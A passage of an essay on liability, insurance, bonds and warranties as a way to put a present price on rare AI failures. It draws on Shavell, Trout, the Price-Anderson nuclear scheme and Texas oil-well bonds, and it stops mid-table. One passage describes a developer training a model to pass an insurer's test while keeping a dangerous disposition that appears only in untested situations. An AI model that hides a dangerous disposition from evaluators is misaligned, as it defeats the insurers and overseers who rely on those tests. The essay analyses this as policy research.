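# Liability, insurance and warranties as a present price on rare AI failures

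## How a rare failure can be made to cost something today

Liability law, insurance, bonds and warranties determine who pays when an activity goes wrong. Their most obvious purpose is to compensate the people harmed. They also give a company that expects to pay for an accident a reason to prevent it, and this incentive interests people who worry about artificial intelligence.

An AI system can behave well in ordinary use and badly in situations that hardly ever arise. Its disposition, meaning what it would do in a given kind of situation even if that situation has never come up, may be dangerous while its record is clean. Buyers, developers and markets keep or drop systems based on what they cost or earn. This selection pressure depends on systems' records, so it does little to reduce tail risk, the risk of very unlikely, very large losses. If developers had to pay every year for the risk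 of a future disaster, a safer system could be sold for less than a riskier one.

Suppose a developer can sell one of two models, and model B earns it $2m a year more than model A. Either model could cause a disaster that costs other people $500m. The probability is 1% a year for B and 0.1% for A, so the expected harm is $5m a year for B and $0.5m for A. B's extra expected harm of $4.5m outweighs its extra earnings of $2m, so society would be $2.5m a year better off with A. No real developer would know these probabilities precisely, but round numbers make it easier to see where each arrangement works and where it fails.

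### Why experience misses a rare failure

If the developer pays nothing for the harm, it sells B, because B earns more. Its customers are unlikely to correct that choice, because few of them will see B fail. A buyer who uses B for five years has a 95% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the fifth power), compared with 99.5% for A. If a buyer is equally likely to have either model and sees no failure in five years, the probability that it is A rises only from 50% to about 51%. B would have to run for 69 years before a failure became more likely than not.

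People who learn by trying things out often do worse than the arithmetic requires. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half sampled the outcomes by pressing two buttons as often as they liked, then picked one to play for real money. In the pair that most resembles A and B, one option lost 3 points for certain and the other lost 32 points one time in ten, which makes the gamble slightly worse on average. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

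One reason was that the students sampled so little. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in all before deciding. In so few draws, a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its probability suggests, or never, and 78% of the students who sampled saw it less often than expected. Students who had seen a rare bad outcome less often than expected chose the option that carried it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest.

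Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe one camp that thinks choice from experience needs its own theory and another that attributes the gap to sampling error. If sampling error explains all of it, pooling the records of many users would help. The experiment is a limited guide to corporate purchasing, because its players were students playing for cents and its rarest event had a probability of 2.5%. But the statistical part of the finding applies even more strongly to a failure with a 1% or 0.1% chance a year, since an even larger share of observers will have seen no failure.

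The students who read the odds chose quite differently from those who sampled outcomes. An insurance premium could also change choices, because it puts a figure on a rare failure before anyone has experienced one.

### Negligence, strict liability, insurance, bonds and warranties

Under negligence, a developer owes damages only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Economists usually count a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it avoids. Selling A instead of B costs $2m a year and avoids $4.5m of expected harm, so a court with these figures would find the sale of B careless. A developer that sold A would owe nothing, even if A caused the disaster. But the court will not have these figures. It would have to work out afterwards what the developer could have known about a disposition that ordinary testing seldom reveals. A developer with clean test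 results for both models would have a credible defence.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes, whether or not it was careless. If it can afford the damages, it expects to pay $5m a year with B and $0.5m with A, which makes A more profitable than B by $2.5m. The court doesn't need to know that A existed. But the developer still pays only after the disaster. Until then, the liability is a forecast in the developer's own planning, and its effect depends on how far ahead the developer looks and how much it has to lose.

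Insurance turns the forecast into a present cost, because the insurer agrees to pay the damages in return for a yearly premium. A risk-based premium rises with the insurer's estimate of that customer's expected loss, so an insurer that just broke even would charge $5m for B and $0.5m for A. (Real premiums also include running costs and usually something for uncertainty.) Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this as a change in timing. Insurance moves part of the loss earlier and part of it later, which replaces a large uncertain cost with a series of small certain ones. The wording of the policy can undo this effect. A policy limit caps what the insurer will pay, and an exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, so an insured developer may still have no cover for the disaster that matters.

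A performance bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a firm posts in advance and forfeits if it fails in its duty. A cash bond has an advantage over ordinary liability because the owners cannot spend the money or move it out of reach before victims can claim it. With a $500m bond, the developer expects to forfeit $5m a year if it sells B and $0.5m if it sells A, the same gap as under full insurance. But if tying up the cash costs the developer 5% a year in forgone returns, it loses $25m a year whichever model it sells, far more than the $4.5m difference between the two. A guarantor that posts the bond for a fee spares the developer this expense, but is then in much the same position as an insurer, and its fee will differ between A and B only if it can tell which model is more likely to fail.

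A warranty is a seller's promise to pay or repair if the product falls short of a stated standard. The seller has to set money aside for expected claims, so a failure-prone product costs more to warrant. A generous warranty also gives buyers some evidence of quality. A warranty usually covers only the buyer, and like liability, it is only as good as the seller's ability to meet the obligation.

### A developer with $100m

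If the developer can pay only $100m, rather than the $500m assumed so far, a disaster takes everything it has, and its owners lose the same amount whether the court awards $100m or $500m. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Under strict liability, this developer expects to pay 1% of $100m, or $1m a year, with B, and $0.1m with A. B adds $0.9m in expected liability but $2m in earnings, so the developer does better with B. For liability alone to reverse the choice, the developer's assets would have to exceed about $222m, which is $2m divided by 0.009, the difference between the two probabilities.

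Full insurance at a risk-based premium adds $4.5m a year to the relative cost of B, so A is well ahead. If the insurer cannot tell the models apart and expects to cover equal numbers of each, it charges everyone the average premium, $2.75m. B is then ahead again by the full $2m. This is a worse result than liability without insurance, where the developer at least has its own $100m at risk. The average premium would not last, because every developer would choose B and the insurer would lose $2.25m a year on each policy. The premium would then rise to $5m for both models.

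| Arrangement (developer has $100m of its own) | Yearly expected cost with A | Yearly expected cost with B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | $2.0m |
| Strict liability, no insurance | $0.1m | $1.0m | $1.1m |
| Negligence, if the court can see that selling B was careless | 0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Strict liability, risk-based policy with a $100m limit | $0.2m | $2.0m | $0.2m |
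| Strict liability, full risk-based insurance | $0.5m | $5.0m | −$2.5m |
| Strict liability, full insurance at one price | $2.75m | $2.75m | $2.0m |

Under the policy with a $100m limit, the developer can pay almost $200m from its own assets and the insurance, which is close to but still short of $222m.

The table leaves out timing, which can also spoil the result. Suppose the developer has already trained B, retraining it into A would cost $6m, and a model stays on sale for two years. The risk-based premium makes A better by $2.5m a year, or $5m over two years. That is less than the cost of retraining, so the developer keeps B. If the insurer had quoted the premium before training began, when both models would have cost the same to build, the developer would have chosen A.

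B has now won in three cases: when too little money stood behind the liability, when the price was the same for A and B, and when the price was not known before the choice. Any scheme that charges for rare failures in advance therefore needs someone who can pay the whole loss, and a price that differs with the risk and is known before the choice is made. Requiring cover for the whole loss is cautious, since $222m of the $500m would be enough here. But if B earned $4m a year more than A instead of $2m, the figure would rise to $444m, and nobody designing a rule can count on knowing the earnings gap.

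### Shavell on firms that cannot pay

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the general argument about assets in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He considered someone who can spend *x* on care, with a probability *p(x)* of an accident that falls as *x* rises, and a loss *L* if the accident happens. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. At that level, one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. A party whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*, so if it has no dislike of risk, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. Each dollar of care saves that party less, so it takes less care, and if its assets are low enough it takes none.

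Shavell distinguished this from a second error, engaging in an activity that does more harm than good. His example was an electric utility with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses. The AI equivalent would be a developer that could release only B or nothing. If B would earn $3m in total and cause $5m of expected harm, it should not be released, but a developer that expected to pay only $1m would release it.

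Shavell also found that negligence encourages more care than strict liability when a firm has few assets. A firm that takes proper care is not liable under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. In the example, the developer of A would save the full 1% of its assets instead of 0.9%, and the asset level at which it switches from B to A falls from $222m to $200m. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, noted, however, that Shavell had treated care as effort, and that where care costs money, strict liability induces more of it than negligence does. A firm near bankruptcy does not bear the full cost of its precautions, because victims could otherwise have collected the money spent on them. This effect is small when failure is unlikely. B's extra $2m of earnings would go to the victims in only one year out of a hundred,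 which is worth $20,000 a year. For tail risks, the choice between the two rules probably depends much more on whether a court can recognise carelessness when there had been no earlier sign of the dangerous disposition.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for damages that the person would never have to bear. For the developer of B, the share is 80%, or $4m of a $5m premium. A risk-neutral firm will never buy such a policy at a fair price, and a risk-averse firm will buy it only once its assets pass a certain level. Under negligence, in the simple version of the model where everyone knows what care the court requires, nobody buys it.

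This is the case for compulsion. Shavell also considered several other remedies and found a flaw in each. Extending liability to a parent company puts more assets at stake, but improves care only to the extent that the parent can control the firm. Safety regulation makes a firm take the required steps but does not make it pay for the remaining harm, so the firm may still do too much of a risky activity. Criminal penalties reach people who cannot pay for all the harm, but they are expensive for society. He also considered banning liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, so that firms would keep their own assets at risk.

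### When insurance reduces care

According to Shavell, a firm required to buy full insurance takes the best level of care if insurers can observe its care and set the premium accordingly, but takes none if they cannot. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears the loss. Shavell imagined a utility with a net worth of $200m that the law obliges to buy a $1bn policy. Frequent inspections and better staff training would make an accident less likely, but if neither affects the premium, the insured utility has no financial reason to pay for them. Without the policy, it would have had some reason to, because an accident could take its $200m.

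*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a simpler rule that bars anyone with less than a certain amount of assets from an activity. The asset rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but it doesn't make the people it admits more careful. It also excludes some people who would have done more good than harm, so the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible loss.

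An insurance requirement can let those poorer participants take part and still make them pay for the risk they create. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes this person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Cutting the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $100 without insurance and $500 with it, if the insurer notices. Shavell showed that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement as long as insurers can observe how much care people take.

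When they cannot, either rule may work better, and insurance can reduce care in two ways. The familiar one is that the insurer pays a bill the customer would otherwise have paid. The less obvious one is that the premium leaves the customer with less to lose, even if an accident would ruin them with or without cover. Take a person with $200,000 who faces a liability of $1m and pays $30,000 for a policy worth $500,000. An accident would still take all their assets, but they now have only $170,000 to protect. In a small model, Shavell showed that a small drop in assets can change the decision to take care. Someone with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on a precaution that lowers the probability of ruin by five percentage points. This reduces their expected loss by 2.50, so the precaution is just worth taking. Once a premium has reduced their assets to about 46, the same precaution saves only about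 2.3, and they stop taking it.

Shavell's comparison concerns individuals, and he made two adjustments for companies. A company can borrow against its expected profits to pay a premium, so compulsory cover is much less likely to shut out useful but poor participants, and full cover becomes attractive if insurers can observe care. But financial requirements tend to do harm when the victims are the company's own customers, because customers already allow for the danger in what they are willing to pay. Shavell noted that this depends on what customers know. The argument for leaving the matter to the market doesn't apply when strangers bear the loss, and it is much weaker if customers learn about an AI model mainly by using it, because 95 in 100 of them will have seen no danger to allow for.

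An insurer that cannot tell its customers apart also faces adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. At a single price of $2.75m, a developer of A rich enough to pay $500m itself would rather bear its expected loss of $0.5m than insure it. An equally rich developer of B would buy the insurance, because its expected loss is $5m. Compulsory insurance keeps the developer of A in the pool but makes it subsidise the developer of B. Trout points out that in some markets anxious and careful people buy the most insurance and overconfident people go without, though he considers it unclear whether companies behave this way.

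### The insurer's own effect on safety

Trout combines these forces by starting with the care that firms would take if liability worked as intended, then subtracting the distorting effects of too few assets, competition, managers' short horizons and the hope of a government rescue. Insurance reduces care a little more through moral hazard, but it can also increase care through what he calls the insurer's regulatory effect, meaning everything the insurer does to hold losses down. The insurer can price each customer separately, leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss, inspect, refuse cover, make cover conditional on certain practices, and pay for safety research. Insurance has a net regulatory effect if these efforts add more care than moral hazard takes away, and a net hazard effect otherwise.

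Under strict liability alone, the developer with $100m prefers model B to the safer model A by $1.1m a year. Full insurance removes the developer's own stake, and this moral hazard adds $0.9m to B's advantage. But B's premium is $4.5m higher than A's, so the insured developer prefers A by $2.5m. The net effect of insurance is a shift of $3.6m towards safety. The insurer does not have to measure the risks exactly to get this result. The developer will choose A as long as B's premium is more than $2m higher, which is a little under half of the true difference in risk.

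Trout expects insurers to see risks that developers miss, partly because of evidence that people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them. He also argues that insurers' trade and regulators give them a professional reason to think about disasters. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to get through a year with 99.5% confidence. He expects insurance to improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and the victims are outsiders, because customers and competition already create some pressure for safety when a product harms its own buyers.

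Trout lists many ways insurance can fail to reduce harm. Insurers want to reduce liability, which is not always the same as reducing harm. If good lawyers and careful handling of damaging records lower the expected payout at less cost than safer design does, insurers may encourage those instead. He concludes that clear and strict liability suits insurance best, because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvring. The evidence from car insurance is mixed. One study he cites found that drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurer in return for possible discounts became 30% safer, while another found strong signs of moral hazard. His framework is mostly theoretical and does not estimate the net effect. He also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though he states that it did not fund the research. The framework shows what would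 have to be true for insurance to help, but whether those conditions held in a particular industry has to be checked against that industry's record.

### Firms, models and training choices

A yearly charge can affect which firms survive, which models a firm sells, and how it trains them. A scheme may well affect only one of these.

Selection among firms requires the least knowledge from the people who set the price. If safer firms pay less, they can undercut the rest and grow, even if nobody understands why they are safer. An asset requirement also selects among firms, but by wealth. It excludes a poor developer of A and admits a rich developer of B, who will switch to A only if enough of that wealth is at stake. Bankruptcy also selects among firms, but only after the disaster.

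An insurance premium can change which model a firm sells only if it depends on the model. An insurer that charges by turnover gives a developer no reason to prefer A to B. Charging by past claims repeats the customers' mistake, because a developer that has sold B for five years has a 95% chance of having had no claims. The insurer has to estimate how each model would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Trout thinks that large policies for catastrophic risks push insurers to make such estimates, because they cannot afford to wait for claims.

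Premiums influence training choices least directly, because a developer settles its data, rewards and safety tests before there is a model to insure. A premium can affect those choices only if the developer can predict how each one will change the later quote. Managers may not look that far ahead. Trout cites research which found that people who hold their posts for a few years and answer for quarterly earnings give little priority to very rare accidents. An insurer can help by publishing in advance what it will reward, but a developer may then train a model to pass the insurer's test without changing the model's disposition. If the developer could make B pass for A by spending $1m a year, it would pay A's premium, keep B's extra earnings, and finish $1m a year ahead of a competitor that really sold A.

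## Nuclear power: compulsory insurance and a shared bill

A nuclear reactor can run for decades without harming anyone outside its fence and still be capable of an accident that costs billions. Its customers can't judge that risk from their electricity supply. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor owners to arrange cover for such an accident in advance, and some writers on AI policy want to copy the scheme.

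### Why insurers held back in the 1950s

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. Insurers had no past accidents on which to base a price, and the worst case would cost far more than they could pay. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people and do $7bn of property damage. By pooling their money, insurers could offer $60m of cover per plant. They also had to guess how the public would react. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an early actuarial paper, describes people's fear of radiation injury as the hardest factor to assess. Radiation releases made headlines even when they were probably harmless.

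Without affordable cover, most utilities refused to build reactors. This was almost the reverse of Shavell's problem, in which a judgment-proof firm takes too many risks because it has little to lose. The utilities had substantial assets, and the prospect of claims larger than those assets kept them out of the business. Congress wanted them to build. The *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, which Hanson (2021) approved in draft as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the law two aims, neither of which is making reactors safer. They are to make sure that money would be available for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment.

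### The layers, from the first dollar to the cap

In 1957 insurers provided a first layer of $60m in cover, and the government promised a second layer of $500m. Congress capped liability at the total of $560m. From 1975 it gradually replaced the government's layer for large reactors with one that the operators paid for.

The first layer is still compulsory private insurance. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, sets it for large reactors at "the maximum amount of liability insurance available from private sources", so its size depends on what insurers will sell, however large the possible harm. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, puts the amount at $500m for each site. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page describes this as a single lifetime limit, so every claim paid reduces what is left. After inflation, the amount has fallen since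 1957, when it was $60m, worth roughly $700m now.

If the damage exceeds $500m, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor. An operator has to pay at most $24.7m per reactor in any one year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a full payment would take more than six years. With 95 reactors taking part (94 in operation and one that has shut down), this second layer comes to about $15bn. The NRC must adjust the payment for inflation at least once every five years, and last did so in *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023).

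If that may not be enough, operators can owe a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9m per reactor, which brings the total to a little over $16bn. Operators are not liable beyond that. Congress has committed to consider whether victims need further help, but it has not promised to pay.

Congress last renewed the act in 2024, extending it by forty years to the end of 2065. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the regulator, the NRC, had recommended an extension of ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were about to deploy new kinds of reactor.

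### One party pays, and gives up most of its defences

After a reactor accident, victims might spend years finding out whether the operator, the manufacturer or a contractor was to blame. Under Price-Anderson, the operator's cover pays victims' claims, whichever of them is liable. Japan and most European countries with nuclear power go further and make the operator the only party victims can sue.

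The act also removes some defences, but only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator then cannot argue that it was careful, that the victim was careless, or that a public body or charity is immune from suit. It also cannot argue that a claim is too old if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury. It can still object that a claimant failed to limit the damage or caused it deliberately. This amounts to strict liability, but the rule has never applied. The NRC decided that even Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American power reactor, did not qualify.

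Channelling also makes the insurers' job easier. According to the NRC, all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the nuclear insurers know which policies a reactor accident would trigger and how much they could lose on each.

### How the insurers rate a plant

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer. Its engineers inspect each site and send the operator their findings and recommendations. ANI uses the inspections to calculate an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's base premium. Reported differences in premium run up to about 40%.

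The premium therefore varies with the insurer's view of the plant, and the operator pays it before any accident, but the sums are small. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m, so the whole 40% differential was worth about $440,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in almost $1m a day. An operator that had to shut down for one day to make a repair would lose more than the differential could save it in a year.

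The premium differential is also small compared with the apparent differences in risk. In the 1990s, plant owners studied their exposure to earthquakes, fires and other hazards, and the estimated chance of reactor core damage varied between plants by several orders of magnitude. Some of that spread came from differences in method, according to the report that Hanson approved. Even so, nuclear premiums vary far less with risk than in the example of models A and B, where a tenfold difference in risk produced a tenfold difference in premium. The insurers also refund part of the premiums when claims have been low, under a plan that applies equally to every plant regardless of its own losses.

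The ratings do seem to track safety. In an appendix to his 2025 article, Trout reports that they correlate with the NRC's own reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's best-known estimate, published in 1975, was one in 20,000. A 1992 review of accident data found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

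Trout treats this as evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe in advance. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, and the insurers may have learned from a meltdown that the government's analysts had not yet seen. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten. Either the plants became much safer after 1979, or the premiums included a generous margin for uncertainty, or both.

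### The shared payment and the industry's own inspectors

What a plant owes under the second layer doesn't depend on its own risk. The best-run plant owes as much as the worst, and neither owes anything until an accident has happened. If each of the 95 reactors had the same one in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that used up the whole layer, the owner of a single reactor would pay about $1.5m a year on average, which is more than its insurance premium. Less than $16,000 of that comes from the risk at its own reactor and the rest comes from the other 94, so the owner would save almost nothing on this bill by making its own reactor perfectly safe.

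Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. But none has much reason to pay for inspections alone, because the others would get most of the benefit. The industry gets around this problem with a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators founded in 1979. INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants and passes good practice from one to another. Utilities that insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own together, must belong to INPO.

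INPO's power comes largely from what it knows about each member. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) retells a case from the political scientist Joseph Rees in which a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, whereas no insurance premium in this industry has been large enough to put a chief executive's job at risk.

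The shared payment doesn't explain all this very well. Congress created it in 1975, at $5m a reactor, but the operators did nothing comparable to INPO until Three Mile Island showed that one company's accident could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. Today's much larger payment may reinforce these motives, but it probably did not create them.

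The payment also depends on operators having the money when it is due. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this risk in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), after limited liability companies had begun to own reactors. Such a company may own little besides the plant, so it could be unable to pay its share if its reactor melts down or a frightened public forces every plant to close. The judgment-proof problem therefore also applies to this layer, which provides more than 90% of the money.

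### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters soon gave money for living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71m, about half of the $140m then available in the first layer of insurance, so no other operator had to contribute.

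The damage to the plant cost much more than the compensation to neighbours. According to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, a separate pool of insurers paid the operator $300m under its property policy, and the clean-up eventually cost about $1bn. The NRC then began to require property insurance too. Each site must currently have at least $1.06bn of cover, which only NEIL provides. The risk of losing the reactor would have given an operator a reason to avoid a meltdown under any liability law.

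The Fukushima accident tested a different design. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable for nuclear damage, with no upper limit. This was formally stricter than anything in the United States, but the law required TEPCO to hold only ¥120bn of cover for the site, about $1.5bn at the time. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state covered those up to the same amount for a fee.

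After the tsunami of March 2011, three reactors melted down. Compensation has since passed ¥10tn, more than eighty times the compulsory cover. TEPCO could not have survived paying this, so the government set up a public body to finance the payments with state bonds. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are to repay the money over decades. Japan ended up with a shared bill after all, but it set the terms after the accident, when they could no longer influence anyone's precautions. The other operators also began contributing while their own reactors were shut down because of the accident.

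Unlimited liability had not led TEPCO to take the most obvious precaution either. In 2008 a calculation for the company showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, and by 2011 it had built no defence against a wave that high. We can't infer from one case how managers in general respond to unlimited liability, but this one fits Shavell's point that a firm can lose only what it has, and a manager usually stands to lose much less than that.

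Neither country had arranged in advance for a loss this large. Depending on the exchange rate, the American scheme's $16bn would cover between a sixth and a quarter of the Fukushima compensation. European arrangements are smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum layers of cover under the Paris Convention, the main European treaty on nuclear liability: €700m of private insurance, €500m from the state where the plant is, and €300m from the member states jointly.

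### Did insurance make reactors safer?

Trout calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent, and American reactors have become safer, but it is hard to credit the insurers alone. The NRC also regulates every plant that ANI inspects, and has its own risk models covering all 94 operating reactors. These models trace how a broken pump, a fire or a staff mistake could lead step by step to a damaged core. In 2019 the NRC's inspectors recorded 422 findings, more than 99% of them of very low significance. Over the ten years to 2020, the events that the NRC counts as possible precursors of an accident became less common in six of eight categories and held steady in the other two.

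Every American plant has had both the regulator and the insurers, so comparing plants can't separate their effects. The correlation between ANI's ratings and the NRC's reports can't either, because the two sets of engineers may have found the same weaknesses independently, or the insurers may have learned about them from the regulator. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, describes the arrangement as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies, which seems the fairest description.

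The premium differentials seem too small to have had much effect. The insurers' inspections and NEIL's rule that its members must join INPO are more plausible influences. Both give engineers access to a plant and make managers listen to them. A regulator could have done the same without insurance, but the insurers had money at stake and an established place in the industry.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

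Critics of Price-Anderson object that operators pay nothing for damage above $16bn, so the public insures them for free. This is hard to dispute as a matter of definition, but the size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States. An accident costing $100bn would leave about $84bn above the cap. Free cover for that excess is worth $8.4m a year per reactor, several times the reactor's premium, if the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, but only $84,000 if the chance is one in a million. Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, built a model of regulators, operators, insurers and consumers partly to correct earlier work on the size and effects of this subsidy.

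Trout defends caps by arguing that every firm's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A cap well above that limit, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, makes the firm pay for more of the risk than unlimited liability would, and TEPCO's case supports him. He also argues that a very high cap would make firms do less of the activity without making them more careful. Even if so, doing less can be the right result. The second error Shavell describes is carrying on an activity that does more harm than good, and a firm may be making that error if it can afford to operate only because strangers bear the losses above the cap.

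### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout would apply the same structure to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They would bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). As under Price-Anderson, a developer would be liable even if it had been careful. He doesn't settle on a cap, but doubts that raising it much above $200bn would make developers any more careful.

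Developers would have to insure this liability, because of both the judgment-proof problem and the winner's curse. If several developers have to guess at the same danger, the one that guesses lowest will spend least on precautions and move fastest, so the market may reward the developer that most underestimates the danger. A premium replaces each developer's guess with the estimate of an outside insurer, which loses money if it guesses too low. Compulsory insurance also stops the safest developers from leaving the pool.

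Trout expects that insurers, with so few accidents to learn from, would have to model how failures could happen, inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Competing insurers often neglect such work because their rivals benefit from it too. He thinks a risk this large would force them into a single pool like ANI, where none could free-ride. A mutual owned by the developers could keep the pool's prices in check, and the government would bear losses too large for insurers to cover. He presents this scheme as a complement to regulation, but one that might be more effective than public agencies currently are.

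*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. That difference matters to insurers. ANI and the NRC can rate a plant that has never had an accident because reactors obey known physics, so an engineer can list the parts whose failure would uncover the core and look up how often such parts fail. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Inspectors can test how it behaves, but a dangerous disposition may appear only in situations that the tests left out.

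A reactor also keeps the same basic design for decades, so an inspection report is still useful years later. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and warn that risk models built on past losses will always lag behind. A rating of this year's AI model may therefore be of little use in judging its successor.

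A release of radiation has a location and a source, and people can measure it, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what would count as an insurable AI incident. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, exclusive liability would make the developer pay for the damage, and the hospital's software supplier would have one less reason to fix its own mistakes.

The number of companies may matter most. The American scheme divides its shared bill among 95 reactors, and a meltdown at one normally leaves the owners of the others able to pay. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and Trout and colleagues report that three of them supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. To raise the same $15bn, five developers would owe $3bn each. Each would have more reason to prevent its own accidents than under the nuclear scheme, because it would pay a fifth of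 the shared bill instead of about a hundredth. But raising Trout's $200bn would require $40bn from each. Private insurers are unlikely to fill much of the gap soon, since after almost seventy years the nuclear pool still insures only the first $500m.

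## Oil wells and fuel tanks: bonds and insurance for firms that could walk away

The nuclear record doesn't let us separate the insurers' effect from the regulator's. Oil wells and petrol stations offer better evidence. There are tens of thousands of them, many belong to firms with few assets, and they leak often enough for economists to count the leaks. Texas and Michigan each changed their rules on a known date, so economists can compare outcomes before and after.

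### How a performance bond works

When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement, because an open well can leak oil, gas and salt water into the groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a company whose wells are running dry may be better off going bankrupt and leaving the work to the state. A well without a solvent owner is called an orphan well.

A performance bond involves an operator, the state and a surety, which is usually an insurance company. The operator, called the "principal" in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Performance Bond* (2021), owes a duty to the state. The surety promises to pay the state up to the amount of the bond if the operator fails in that duty, and the operator pays the surety a yearly premium in return. Texas also accepts a bank's letter of credit or a cash deposit, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Individual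 & Blanket Performance Bonds Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005).

Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety that has paid a claim can demand the money back from the operator it guaranteed. It loses money only if the operator can't repay, so it studies the operator's finances as well as its wells. On a $50,000 bond, the break-even premium is $500 a year for an operator with a 1% chance each year of going bankrupt with its wells unplugged, and $5,000 for one with a 10% chance. The surety may also ask for collateral, or refuse to issue the bond. An operator that no surety will guarantee has to put up the cash itself or leave the business.

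The premium therefore reflects the operator's wealth as well as its care. A rich, careless operator may pay very little, because the surety expects to recover its money from it. The low premium matters less in this case because the operator's own assets are already at stake. The bond is meant for Shavell's judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause.

### Texas makes every driller post a bond

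In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Until then the state had only a partial requirement. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to measure the law's effects.

Texas phased in the bond requirement, so Boomhower could compare the production of bonded and unbonded firms in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. Every operator has to renew its licence once a year, in a month assigned by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. From March 2002 an operator needed a bond at its next renewal, so some needed one at once and others had almost a year longer. Companies could not choose their month, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports no significant differences in output or number of leases between the twelve renewal-month groups.

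Most of the 8,235 operators were small. A fifth had yearly revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths below about $1.05m, in 2010 dollars. The table shows the percentage of firms already producing before 1997 that left the industry each year. The years run from March to February, so the rule came into force during 2002.

| Size of firm | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
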